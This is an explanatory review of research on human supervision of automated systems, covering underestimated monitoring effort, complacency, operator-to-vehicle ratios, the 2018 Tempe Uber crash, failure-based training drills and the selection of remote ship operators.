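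When the number of ships itself rose from two to 15, difficulty ratings rose from 2.37 to 4.06 and use of the aid rose from 45% to 78%. The thesis concludes that perceived workload influenced the use of automation, but the task had also become harder, so the comparison can't separate the effect of perceived workload from that of actual workload. Across individuals, difficulty ratings were unrelated to use of the aid (correlation −0.009). Trust in the aid minus self-confidence predicted its use better (correlation 0.32), but accounted for only about a tenth of the variation.

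These participants rated how hard it was to find a hostile ship, and choosing an aid does not show how hard someone expects it to be to supervise. The experiments do suggest that the benefit people see in automation can be quite different from the benefit they get, so those who gain most from it are not necessarily the ones its benefits would mislead.

Experienced people can also misjudge the benefit. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced software developers worked on code they knew well. The developers expected AI tools to shorten their work by 24% and afterwards believed the tools had shortened it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. METR's 2026 follow-up pointed towards a speed-up with newer tools, but METR considered the estimate unreliable, partly because some developers left out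 tasks they did not want to do without AI.

METR measured how long the work took but didn't measure effort. Developers who take longer with an AI tool may still find the work less tiring, and might be judging that relief when asked about speed. The trial is an example of experienced developers misjudging one benefit of automation, but it doesn't show that they underestimated the effort of checking the tools' output.

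### Easy work or unfamiliar work

Newcomers may think supervising automation is easy because it really is, or because they don't know what it involves. In either case, the benefits of automation would not be hiding the effort.

Automation can lower workload as well as raise it, sometimes within the same job. The European Union Agency for Railways gives the example of airline pilots, who can have too little to do while cruising and too much during take-off and landing. In the Dutch experiment, automation barely slowed drivers' responses on the quiet road. If monitoring adds 5 to the load in the ship example instead of 35, an operator who forgets to count it expects 20 and meets 25, so her estimate is still nearly right.

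Low demand can also lead operators to overestimate how much more they could handle, even when they are right that the current work is easy. According to the theory Young describes, people's attention degrades when they have very little to do, so they can cope with less. Suppose an operator's capacity falls from 100 to 60 during a quiet shift. An emergency that demands 70 would then be too much for her, though she could have handled it when fresh.

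The other rival explanation is ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about a job might guess a workload near the middle of the scale, perhaps 50. That guess is 30 points too low if the job turns out to be an 80, and 30 points too high if it turns out to be a 20. Beginners in demanding control rooms would therefore underestimate their workload on average, even if they had no opinion about automation.

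If people underestimate effort because they lack experience, they should do so in manual jobs too. If people who have never driven remotely underestimate how hard it is to steer a vehicle through a video link without automation, the benefits of automation can't be the reason. Patton cites an experiment by Horrey and colleagues (2009) that suggests people can miss added work even in a familiar activity. With no automated help to distract them from the extra demand, drivers rated driving with a second task as no more difficult than driving alone, although they performed significantly worse.

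To support the claim over these rival explanations, researchers would need to find that people who see greater benefits in automation forecast less effort than people who know the job equally well but see fewer benefits, and that the lower forecasts are too low. Existing studies rarely include any forecast of effort.

### Changing what people believe about automation

The most direct way to test whether perceived benefits cause the error is to change what benefits people perceive. Experiments on the placebo effect of AI have come close to doing this. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), participants solved word puzzles with a sham AI system that they believed adapted to signals from their bodies. They expected to perform better with it and still believed in it afterwards, but it did not change their workload or how many errors they made.

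*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023) tried to create the opposite expectation by warning some participants that an AI system would make their task harder and more stressful. They still believed that it would improve their performance. Participants who thought the AI was active responded slightly faster and more accurately, but this belief again had no effect on workload.

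These results suggest that people readily believe in the benefits of AI and that a warning may not change their minds. They don't support the idea that this belief makes work feel easier. But a sham system produces nothing to check, so participants had no monitoring work to overlook. The workload results also describe the task as people performed it, whereas the claim is largely about what they expect beforehand.

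Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in an experiment Patton describes, had people read that an automated system was either more or less reliable than it really was. As people used the system, their estimates moved towards its true reliability but did not reach it. An inflated first impression can therefore outlast some experience with the system. If beliefs about reliability also affect how much effort people expect monitoring to take, that expectation might be just as slow to correct, but the experiment concerned only beliefs about reliability.

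No published experiment seems to have changed the benefits people see in automation and then measured how much effort they expect supervising it to take.

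## What follows when the effort is underestimated?

Underestimating the effort of supervising causes harm only when it changes what the operator does. Suppose she expects a night shift watching four automated ships to be easy, so she brings some paperwork. The paperwork fills the time, and she checks each ship every 20 minutes instead of every 10. One ship starts to drift off its route just after a check, and she notices almost 20 minutes later. By then the ship is close to a sandbank, and she has to take over in a hurry without knowing how the ship got there.

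Researchers have tested the later steps in this chain better than the earlier ones. The gamers and navigators who supervised simulated vessels performed worse when they had little time to act. Experiments on complacency also show that people miss more of an automated system's failures when they have other tasks to do.

Only indirect evidence suggests that a low estimate of effort leads people to take on those other tasks. The Volvo owners looked at a second task for longer at a time, and the Utah commuters did more unrelated activities as the weeks passed, but neither result shows that the people who thought supervising was easiest took on the most other tasks. Causation could also run the other way, since an operator who does paperwork through an uneventful night may conclude that supervising takes little effort.

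The idea that operators pay less attention when they underestimate the effort is an inference. It is plausible because they have to decide how closely to watch before they know what the shift will require. To test it, researchers could give two groups the same monitoring task, convince one group that it is easy, and count how often each group checks the system. Patton's attempt to make a task seem harder without changing it shows that this kind of manipulation is difficult.

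Operators who underestimate the effort can still stay attentive. This seems to have happened with the Tesla owners in the Dutch experiment, who found the work easy but were repeatedly reminded to keep watching. A control room rule that every ship be checked every ten minutes might similarly protect an operator who underestimates the effort.

### Complacency

Complacency means checking automation less often than its reliability warrants. In their research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that it appears mainly when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

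In the classic experiments, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored engine gauges and corrected faults. Participants had to catch any faults the automation missed. They caught far fewer when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught most of them. The review therefore attributes complacency to where people direct their attention rather than to laziness. Someone who has learned that the automation usually handles the gauges correctly spends more time on the manual tasks.

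The review found complacency in beginners and in experts, including pilots and air traffic controllers, and simple practice did not remove it. This suggests that experience with a task does not make people immune to complacency. It is less clear whether the same is true of experience supervising automation, because the experts were skilled mainly in flying or directing aircraft. Still, the finding is evidence against the view that only newcomers are harmed.

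An operator can be complacent without underestimating the effort of monitoring. She may know that watching the gauges properly is hard work and neglect them because the target needs immediate attention. In the review, complacency also includes looking straight at a gauge and failing to take in what it shows.

A missed failure does not prove complacency. If a system fails once in a thousand hours and other work is urgent, checking it rarely may be the best use of the operator's time, and an operator who checks at sensible intervals will still miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers need to work out how often an ideal operator would check and compare that with how often people actually check. Many experiments have only compared how many failures people catch with and without automation.

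### How many vehicles can one person handle?

A company can also build an underestimate of this effort into its staffing plan, where it affects every shift. Koopman points out in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that the ratio of people to vehicles affects profit, and that putting a safety driver inside each vehicle requires one person per vehicle.

Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can operate effectively the "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from two quantities: how long a robot can be left alone before its performance drops too low, and how much effort it takes to put it right. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a vehicle spends waiting for the operator:

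vehicles per operator = time alone ÷ (handling time + waiting time) + 1

Suppose a delivery robot can run alone for 180 seconds, and the company believes an operator needs 20 seconds to handle each call for help. Nine 20-second calls fill the 180 seconds, so the company expects her to supervise ten robots: the one she is handling and nine running alone. But if each call really takes 40 seconds, and a robot waits 20 seconds for her to get to it, she can supervise only four.

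| Case | Time alone | Handling | Waiting | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company believes | 180 s | 20 s | 0 s | 10 |
| Real handling time, no waiting | 180 s | 40 s | 0 s | 5.5 |
| Real handling time and waiting | 180 s | 40 s | 20 s | 4 |

If the company gives her ten robots anyway, she needs 400 seconds to help each one once, even if she never pauses. In that time each robot runs for 180 seconds, gets help for 40 and waits for 180, so it spends nearly half its time waiting for her.

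A company could arrive at 20 seconds by timing only what it can see. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide handling into four parts: monitoring the robots and choosing which one needs help, recalling that robot's goals and problems, working out what to do, and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command is a minor part when someone operates several robots. The other three parts happen mostly in the operator's head, and the claim about underestimated effort concerns this mental work.

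But the formula measures only time, not mental effort. Two operators may both take 40 seconds per call, one comfortably and the other at the limit of her concentration. A company that times complete calls on real shifts can apply the formula correctly even if all its operators think the job is easy. Their misjudgement affects the plan only if the company relies on their opinion, for example by asking them after a quiet week how many more robots they could supervise.

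### Why the formula tends to be too generous

Cummings and Mitchell stress that the formula gives an upper limit. At that limit the operator has no slack, and they cite studies in which performance became significantly worse once people were busy more than 70% of the time. On the company's own figures, staying within 70% would mean seven robots instead of ten. With four robots and the real figures, she would handle calls two-thirds of the time.

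Handling time also rises with the number of robots. Olsen and Goodrich explain that the operator has to remember what each robot is doing, and people can keep track of only a few at once. Handling times measured in a trial with two robots will therefore be too low for an operator supervising ten.

Waiting time may be the hardest to foresee. Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people, nine of them with some piloting experience, to supervise four simulated military drones. The drones flew planned routes to their targets, and the participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. After at least 90 minutes of training, each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13. Each group of three used a different version of the software, ranging from a table of times to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the operator stopped it within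 30 seconds.

Drones waited while the operator worked on their problem, was busy with another drone, or had not noticed that anything was wrong. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the harder session into the formula, the predicted number of drones per operator fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software. It fell least with the most automated version, where operators had the least to do by hand but still overlooked problems.

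One version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested how to avoid them. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones' current problems. They were working hard, so their lapses did not come from expecting an easy job.

With only three people per version, the exact percentages are unreliable. The researchers also treated inactivity on the screen as a sign that an operator had overlooked a problem, but an operator silently thinking about the problem would also be inactive. Still, unnoticed problems caused an average of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 35 seconds for queues, and silent thought is unlikely to account for most of that difference.

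The time a robot can be left alone also depends partly on the operator. Olsen and Wood first measured this time by giving simulated robots random goals and recording how long they ran without help. People consistently left the robots alone for less time than that. They redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, and gave it short, easy goals when they did not trust it with longer ones.

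Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (*Fan-Out Revisited*, 2025) distinguish how long a robot can run by itself from how long its operator thinks it can. In their study, two older formulas overestimated how many robots people could manage. The further an operator's estimate was from the robot's real ability, the further the number of robots they could manage fell below what that ability would allow.

Both cautious and complacent operators can lose capacity this way. In the earlier delivery robot example, each robot can run unattended for 180 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of handling, with no queue. An operator who trusts a robot for only 80 seconds can manage five instead of ten. If she trusts it for 300 seconds and no alarm alerts her, it is stuck for 120 seconds each time, and by the formula she can manage about two. The novices who intervened too early with the tunnel robot resemble the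 cautious operator, but someone who underestimates the effort of monitoring is more likely to resemble the complacent one.

### Watching three to nine cars

Bogg and Birrell's *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) tested monitoring by itself. At Coventry University, 24 people watched three, five, seven and nine simulated automated cars in a suburb modelled on the city. They decided whether a car needed help and, if so, passed it to a separate remote operator, so the difficulty of fixing the problem did not affect the results. The researchers measured their performance, perceived workload, situation awareness and decisions.

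Situation awareness was best with five cars, and monitoring was best with five to seven. With only three, participants tended to micromanage. They misread situations and handed over cars that needed no help.

Accounts of performance with nine cars conflict. The paper's abstract reports that people could temporarily manage up to nine without a significant drop in performance. The university's announcement, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), reports that performance "dropped considerably" at nine and that one person can safely monitor five. The difference may arise because a drop can look considerable in a sample of 24 without being statistically significant. Either way, the study supports a limit of five to seven cars better than a limit of nine.

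According to the university, the participants were experienced drivers with limited monitoring experience, and they took 13 seconds on average to respond. The study therefore does not show whether experienced supervisors could watch more.

A second paper on the experiment, Bogg and Birrell's *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026), explains the needless handovers. The longer a car stood still, the more likely participants were to step in (a correlation of 0.83). Over half of the needless interventions came while a car was picking up or dropping off passengers. These stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and participants could not see whether the passengers were making progress. One participant described starting to doubt whether such a stop was deliberate.

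Normally, the border around a car's video turned amber once the car had stood still for ten seconds. Bogg and Birrell left this alert out for some stops, expecting participants to miss more cars in trouble, but they intervened more often, whether or not the car needed help. Bogg and Birrell suggest that the alert reassured people that the car was aware of its situation. But the stops without an alert always came at the end of a car's video, so tiredness or impatience may have contributed.

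The needless handovers do not fit the idea that easy work leads to neglect. Watching three cars should have been the easiest condition, yet people intervened more than they needed to. But each trial lasted 15 minutes, and each car made a stop designed to prompt an intervention about every ten minutes, so someone watching three cars faced one about every three minutes. Boredom and complacency had little time to develop. On a real night shift, people might intervene too little.

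The study also shows why the formula does not suit pure monitoring. With ten minutes between such stops and 13 seconds to respond to each, the formula gives 47 cars per person, many times the number at which people monitored best. It assumes that a car can be left alone between problems, but an operator who has to discover the problems herself can look away from a car only for as long as that is safe.

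Requests for assistance helped participants discover the cars' difficulties. Participants provided assistance 92% of the time when a car signalled for it, and left the car alone 94% of the time when it did not. A range of five to seven may therefore be too high for cars that do not detect their own difficulties.

### Thirty cars or more

Bogg, Birrell, Medojevic and colleagues (2026) report in *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* that some business models propose one remote operator for more than 30 vehicles. They trace such plans to the optimistic premise that a remote operator can easily replace a safety driver in the vehicle. They argue that the remote job is fundamentally different, since the operator works with delayed images, divided attention and a higher mental workload.

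Waymo's figures imply a similar ratio. The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026) reports that Waymo had an estimated 2,500 vehicles in early 2026, or about 36 for each of the roughly 70 agents on duty. This ratio is a rough calculation, not a company figure, and it is lower when some of the cars are parked.

The Coventry participants had to watch every car, while Waymo's agents wait until a car requests help, so the comparison does not show that Waymo gives its agents five or six times as many cars as they can handle. According to Business Day, Waymo also says that its cars can reject an agent's advice, usually resolve the problem without help, and keep making decisions while they wait. A separate team in the United States handles crashes and other safety incidents.

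The formula suits this kind of work better. If handling and waiting took 30 seconds per request, a ratio of 36 would require each car to run for about 17 minutes between requests. Waymo would not disclose how often its agents step in, so it is unknown whether its cars run that long.

Averages also don't show surges in requests from many cars at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo said that its cars had crossed thousands of junctions where the lights were out, but that a surge of requests for confirmation had created a backlog, and that late answers had added to the congestion. A staffing plan based on demand on an ordinary Saturday would not have covered this surge.

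How long a car can be left alone may also change as a company expands. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars, now in 15 American cities, keep meeting situations they have no script for. A ratio of cars to operators that works in a familiar city may be too high for a new one.

None of this shows that robotaxi companies underestimate mental effort. A company may have measured the work carefully and found that 36 cars are manageable. Or it may know the job is hard and accept the risk to save money.

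### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The person supervising the car was sitting in it. The National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

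The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. When it finally detected the danger, it suppressed braking for a second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety operator had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television programme. She looked up about a second before the impact and turned the wheel too late to avoid hitting Herzberg.

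The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its operators poorly and lacking adequate means of countering their complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. The company recorded video of its operators but rarely reviewed the footage, so nobody corrected the habit of looking at a phone.

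This case has all the later steps in the chain: a side task, few checks, late detection and a failed takeover. But the investigators could not show the first step, that the operator had underestimated the demand, because they had no forecast or workload rating from her and no measure of her spare capacity. She may have believed that the car needed little watching, or she may just as well have known that it needed constant attention and looked at the phone because the drive was dull.

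She was also experienced, having supervised the car on the same route many times. After a long run of uneventful trips, she could have come to believe that looking away was safe. That fits an explanation based on quiet shifts better than one based on inexperience.

Uber's managers may have made the same misjudgement when they removed the second crew member, by assuming that one person could watch the road alone for hours without losing concentration. The board's criticism of Uber's risk assessment is consistent with this, but Uber could also have removed the second person to save money or because it considered their duties unimportant. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again and began monitoring their attention in real time.

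## How can training correct the misjudgement?

A supervisor of automated ships may know that the software has trouble recognising small fishing boats and be able to steer past one by remote control, yet still think that watching for them for an hour takes little mental effort. Lessons about the software's limits and practice at steering would not correct this, because neither makes her estimate her own mental effort and compare the estimate with a measurement.

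Training usually covers what the automation cannot do and how to intervene. Practice clearly helps people intervene, but a trainee can drive hundreds of kilometres by remote control without anyone asking how much spare attention she has. The novices who supervised the tunnel robot had also received some training, yet they were about as confident as the experts.

### Rote drills in air defence

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) examined the US Army's training for Patriot, a missile system that can engage targets automatically while its crew monitors it. During the Iraq war, Patriot units had fired on friendly forces after the system misclassified them. Boards of inquiry partly blamed crew training, which they criticised for emphasising "rote drills rather than high-level judgment".

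The report divides skilled performance into knowing the facts and rules, working out what to do (which includes analysis, planning, anticipation and self-monitoring), and carrying out the decision. Army trainees learned the facts in a classroom and practised operating the controls in a simulator, but they had little practice in working out what to do.

Self-monitoring comes closest to judging one's own load, but it is broader. A crew member might notice that his decisions are getting worse without realising that he is running out of attention. Hawley and colleagues recommend realistic scenarios, a review after each exercise and enough time to become skilled. The review would be a good time to compare the load a trainee expected with the load an instructor measured.

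Like Bainbridge, Hawley and colleagues argue that automation often increases the need for training, which managers may not expect. Operators have to learn both automatic and manual operation, and they have more indicators to watch even if they have less to do from moment to moment.

Training can also make supervision easier. The report cites evidence that highly skilled people maintain situation awareness with less effort and recover it faster after an interruption, so a veteran's lower workload rating may be accurate. The criticisms of Patriot training date from 2005 and may not apply to how the Army trains its crews now.

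### Meeting failures instead of hearing about them

Instructors can warn trainees that automation fails, or let them experience a failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two approaches with 24 engineering students in Berlin, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid's work by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading disappeared after ten seconds, so the researchers could count the checks. The students also had to record a value every minute and respond to a symbol that appeared at random.

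All the students first learned to find and manage faults by hand. The researchers then introduced the aid, warned everyone that it could fail and told them to check it. For half the students, the aid detected all ten faults during training. For the others, it missed two, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received a warning, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The second group had also checked more while the system seemed to be working normally, clicking about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

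When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the groups did about equally well, with 22% and 18% overlooking it. The warned students had apparently learned from the first missed fault what the others had learned in training. Operators can learn this safely in a simulator, but in a control room the first missed fault may run a ship aground.

Encountering faults that the aid had missed did not make students check its diagnoses more carefully. Both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups.

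Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006) with the opposite result. Trainees who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look for faults more often when the aid reported none. People seem to become wary only of the function they have seen fail. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every automated function. For a remote driving assistant, these might include an obstacle the car has not detected and a suggested path that leads into a closed lane.

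The evidence on the first missed fault comes from very few people. The percentages imply 8 of 10 warned students and 2 of 11 with experience of failures. The test was also on the same day as the training with the aid, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, used a similar simulation with 88 engineering students. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had seen the earlier error (4.5%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44 (20.4%). The paper reports a p-value below 0.03, but an exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 0.05.

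Some students checked the readings without taking them in. Of the 11 who followed the wrong advice, five had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, but four of them could not correctly recall what the readings had shown. An instructor who counted only how often trainees opened a display would wrongly conclude that these students had monitored well.

The research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent people from relying on wrong automated advice. The two Berlin experiments suggest that experiencing failures can reduce these errors but not eliminate them, and only for the kind of failure that trainees have experienced.

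Neither Berlin paper reports how much effort the students thought checking took. Students who had seen the aid fail may have checked more because they trusted it less, while still thinking that checking was easy. Exposure to failures can therefore make supervision safer without correcting misjudgements of the effort it takes.

### Seafarers and a drifting compass

In *Transition towards autonomous shipping*, a doctoral thesis at Newcastle University, Chan (2024) tested people with much more relevant task experience. The participants were 30 qualified navigation officers and 30 people still working towards that qualification, all with at least 12 months' experience of keeping watch at sea.

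Each participant watched one of two five-minute videos. One explained situation awareness, complacency and overreliance on automation. The other explained the autopilot, the electronic chart and the radar. Each participant then spent 30 minutes alone on the simulated bridge of a very large container ship, with paperwork to complete and alarms sounding every five minutes.

After twelve and a half minutes, the compass that guided the autopilot began to drift, and the ship turned off course by about one degree a minute. The radar display still showed the planned heading of 270 degrees, unless the participant switched it to the second compass. Other clues included the clicking of the magnetic compass and the movement of the clouds. Twelve and a half minutes after the fault began, an alarm warned that the ship had strayed too far from its route.

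Half of those who had watched the video on complacency recognised the fault, compared with 10% of those who had watched the technical video. Only three of the 60 participants followed the correct procedure to diagnose it. The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but without a group that watched no video, we can't tell whether the technical video gave participants false reassurance or had no effect. Participants also watched the complacency video minutes before the test, so its effect might wear off after a few shifts.

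Experience at sea did not reliably protect people. Chan's percentages and statistical tests fit the following breakdown:

| Group | Recognised the fault after the complacency video | Recognised the fault after the technical video |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified officers | 10 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Not yet qualified | 5 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Qualified officers did better within each video group, but neither difference was statistically significant. In Chan's earlier pilot study, 90% of the 50 participants responded to a mechanical rudder fault, but only 30% responded to the drifting compass. Half of the qualified second and third officers missed the drift.

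NASA-TLX workload ratings hardly differed between participants who recognised the fault in the main experiment and those who did not. The ratings covered the whole half hour, including the paperwork, so a participant who ignored the ship to fill in forms could have been just as busy as one who watched it carefully. An instructor could not tell from these ratings alone which participants had supervised the ship.

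The unqualified participants who had watched the complacency video rated the exercise as more hurried and more physically demanding than some of the qualified officers did. These ratings do not suggest that they underestimated the load. However, the difference appeared on only two of the six scales, and the exercise may really have been harder for them.

### Why more quiet hours may not help

More hours with reliable automation could make operators worse at judging the effort of supervision. Reichenbach and colleagues propose that each correct piece of advice increases an operator's trust, which leads her to check less. If nothing goes wrong, she has a reason to check even less. An operator who judges the job by the effort she puts in would find it easier over time, and would underestimate the effort that proper supervision requires. This could help explain why the Tesla owners gave such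 low workload ratings.

The experiment supports only part of this account. Students' trust rose as the aid kept working, but those who had received 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow the final wrong one than those who had received five (5 of 44 and 6 of 44). Checking did not fall significantly either. But the longest sessions lasted only two hours, and a habit of checking less might take months to develop.

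Students who met a failure at the start took about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their initial trust in the system, but they continued to check 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% among those who had met no failure. An occasional failure might therefore keep operators checking even after they trust the system again. The experiment does not show whether the effect would last until a refresher course six months later.

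If a system fails at random once every 2,000 hours on average, an operator who supervises it for 1,600 hours a year has a 45% chance of seeing no failure that year. Refresher training should therefore depend partly on how long it has been since an operator last dealt with a failure, and not only on her total hours.

A failure drill should begin with a quiet period, and trainees should not know when the failure will come or what it will be. Some sessions should contain no failure. Otherwise trainees may come to expect one every time and intervene needlessly, as people did while watching three simulated cars in Coventry. Hawley and colleagues point out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so a drill must also teach trainees to compare independent sources of information, such as the two compasses in Chan's simulator.

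### A proposed exercise

The proposed exercise below combines exposure to failures with practice in judging one's own mental load. It is meant for trainees who already know how to operate the system.

1. The trainee responds to the tones of the detection-response task, first with nothing else to do and then while repeating numbers aloud. The instructor shows her how much the numbers slowed her responses. This gives her a sense of what a slowdown of 50 or 200 milliseconds means.
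2. The instructor describes the coming session: six ships, 90 minutes and some routine paperwork. The trainee forecasts the mental demand of a quiet period and of a failure, and how much each will slow her responses to the tone. She also forecasts how often she will check each ship.
3. She supervises the session. One failure occurs without an alarm while she has other work to do. The tones play only during short parts of the session because they add some load of their own.
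4. Before seeing any measurements, she rates the mental demand of the quiet period and the failure separately. She also estimates how much her responses slowed and how often she checked, and describes what the displays showed before the failure.
5. The instructor shows her the measurements beside her forecasts and estimates, and they replay the parts where these differed most.
6. She repeats the exercise several weeks later with a different failure and, on another day, with no failure.

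One experiment supports using a failure without an alarm in training drills. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor several automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Participants failed to notice the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. They also detected failures less well under high workload, so a drill with no other tasks would probably make the job look too easy.

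An invented set of results shows what the trainee could learn:

| | Forecast | Her estimate afterwards | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand, quiet period | 20 points | 30 points | – |
| Mental demand, failure | 50 points | 75 points | – |
| Slowdown in responses, quiet period | 20 ms | 30 ms | 70 ms |
| Slowdown in responses, failure | 60 ms | 150 ms | 180 ms |
| Checks of each ship per hour | 6 | 6 | 3 |

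This trainee expected the failure to be much easier than she later found it. Afterwards, she judged its effect fairly well, noticing 150 of the 180 milliseconds by which it slowed her responses. But she noticed less than half of the slowdown in the quiet period. A drill that reviewed only the failure would miss this error.

She also checked each ship half as often as she thought, so her measured load in the quiet period may be lower than it would have been if she had monitored properly. The instructor should have her repeat that period with the six checks an hour she had planned, and compare the load again. He should also ask how sleepy she felt, to rule out drowsiness.

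The instructor should compare forecast ratings only with later ratings, and forecast response times only with measured ones. Managers should keep the results out of decisions about promotion or dismissal, because trainees who think a high rating will count against them have a reason to hide the effort.

### How to test the exercise

A trial would need to show that the exercise improves both judgement and supervision. Researchers could randomly assign new operators to three groups with equal training time. The first group would practise with reliable automation, the second would experience failures without making forecasts, and the third would do the full exercise.

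A week later and again after three months, every operator would supervise a quiet session and a demanding one, with failures they had not met before. Assessors who did not know which training each operator had received would record how far forecast response times were from measured ones. They would also count checks, missed failures and needless interventions.

The quiet session matters because trainees could learn to forecast a high load every time. Their forecasts would then look better on hard shifts without any improvement in their judgement. Trainees who had learned to judge their load would forecast a lower load for the quiet session than for the demanding one, and would be roughly right about both.

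If the full exercise improved forecasts but not supervision, compared with exposure to failures alone, companies could leave out the forecasts. If it improved both, that would be evidence that judging one's own load is a useful skill to teach. Including both experienced supervisors and novices would show whether beginners need the training most.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than the Berlin experiments. If 40% of operators who had experienced failures in training missed a later one, and the full exercise cut that to 20%, researchers would need about 80 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Three groups would require about 240 operators, so several companies would probably have to take part.

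### Would alerts and better displays do more?

A company could reasonably argue that it should redesign the control room before retraining its operators. A good display helps every operator on every shift, and its benefit does not fade between refresher courses. The drone operators worked much faster with an improved display, and the people watching cars in Coventry usually responded when a car signalled for help.

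Chan's experiment is another argument for better design. The ship had two compasses, and by the end of the exercise their readings differed by about 17 degrees. Software could have compared the readings continuously and displayed a warning when they began to differ. Such a warning would probably have helped more people than either video, although Chan did not test it.

The simulator's existing alarm was much less useful. When it sounded, nine participants had already recognised the fault. Of the other 51, only nine recognised it in the five minutes that remained. By then they had heard several alarms that required little action, and Chan suggests that such alarms may lead people to ignore later ones. An additional alarm can therefore fail if operators have learned that most alarms do not matter.

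Alerts also cannot help when the automation fails to detect a problem. The Berlin students who overlooked the first missed fault had been relying on an alarm that had always worked. Foroughi and colleagues also found that people tend to miss silent failures. Exposing operators to failures in training is most valuable for these cases.

None of these experiments directly compared better alerts with better training, so they cannot show which would prevent more accidents for the same money. It makes sense to add alerts for failures that software can detect reliably, and then train operators for the rest. A new display also changes how much effort the work takes, so even operators who judged the old system accurately should repeat the forecasting exercise after a redesign.

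## Who should be selected as a remote operator?

In 2023, a few months before it was due to start running ships from shore, the marine survey company Ocean Infinity was still debating whether to staff its control room with young gamers, who can follow several screens at once, or to prioritize long experience at sea. Hook, who spoke for the company in Marine News (2023), said it expected to start with a mix. Hook envied air traffic control for recruiting to narrow criteria and rejecting most applicants, though that field has had time to learn which people it wants.

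### Mariners, gamers or newcomers

The argument for selecting mariners is that they know what the screens leave out. AMC Search's *Marine Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) for Mates/Masters*, the description of a course for experienced navigators, warns that a remote operator has no window and cannot feel the vessel roll or turn, and that the ship may respond late to orders. Someone who has handled ships can work out from a heading and a wind speed how the vessel is probably moving, while a gamer may not realise that anything is missing.

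Experience at sea can also help people notice that an instrument is wrong. In one set of British simulator exercises, a false satellite signal shifted a container ship's displayed position by 300 metres every two minutes. Cadets and navigators with moderate experience took eight minutes on average to notice, by which time the error had reached 1.2 kilometres. Senior mariners noticed almost at once. But they were working in teams on a conventional bridge, so the exercises do not show how well one of them would do alone in a control centre.

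Seafar's *Captain/Operator*, a job advertisement for steering inland vessels remotely, calls for a captain's certificate and experience with such vessels. Employers have good reason to want this background in operators who will steer.

Gamers are used to working from a screen without motion cues. In Jernberg and Andersson's simulators, three drivers mentioned the changing video delay without having been told about it, and two of them competed in online racing. This is at best a hint that gaming experience helps. But in the ship simulations by Kaarstad and colleagues, the gamers had particular trouble with some displays.

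The strongest argument against relying on mariners is that there are too few of them. HGK Shipping, a German river cargo company, is testing remote navigation for this reason. The captains of its 350 vessels are about 55 on average, and its head, Steffen Bauer, told AFP that the company would lose 30% of its sailors by 2030 if it did nothing (*German group mulls remote-controlled ships to fix skipper shortage*, 2024). In *The professional profile of the remote operator*, Plawenn-Salvini and Gudmestad (2024) point out that staffing control centres with mariners makes the shortage worse, and they call for an alternative.

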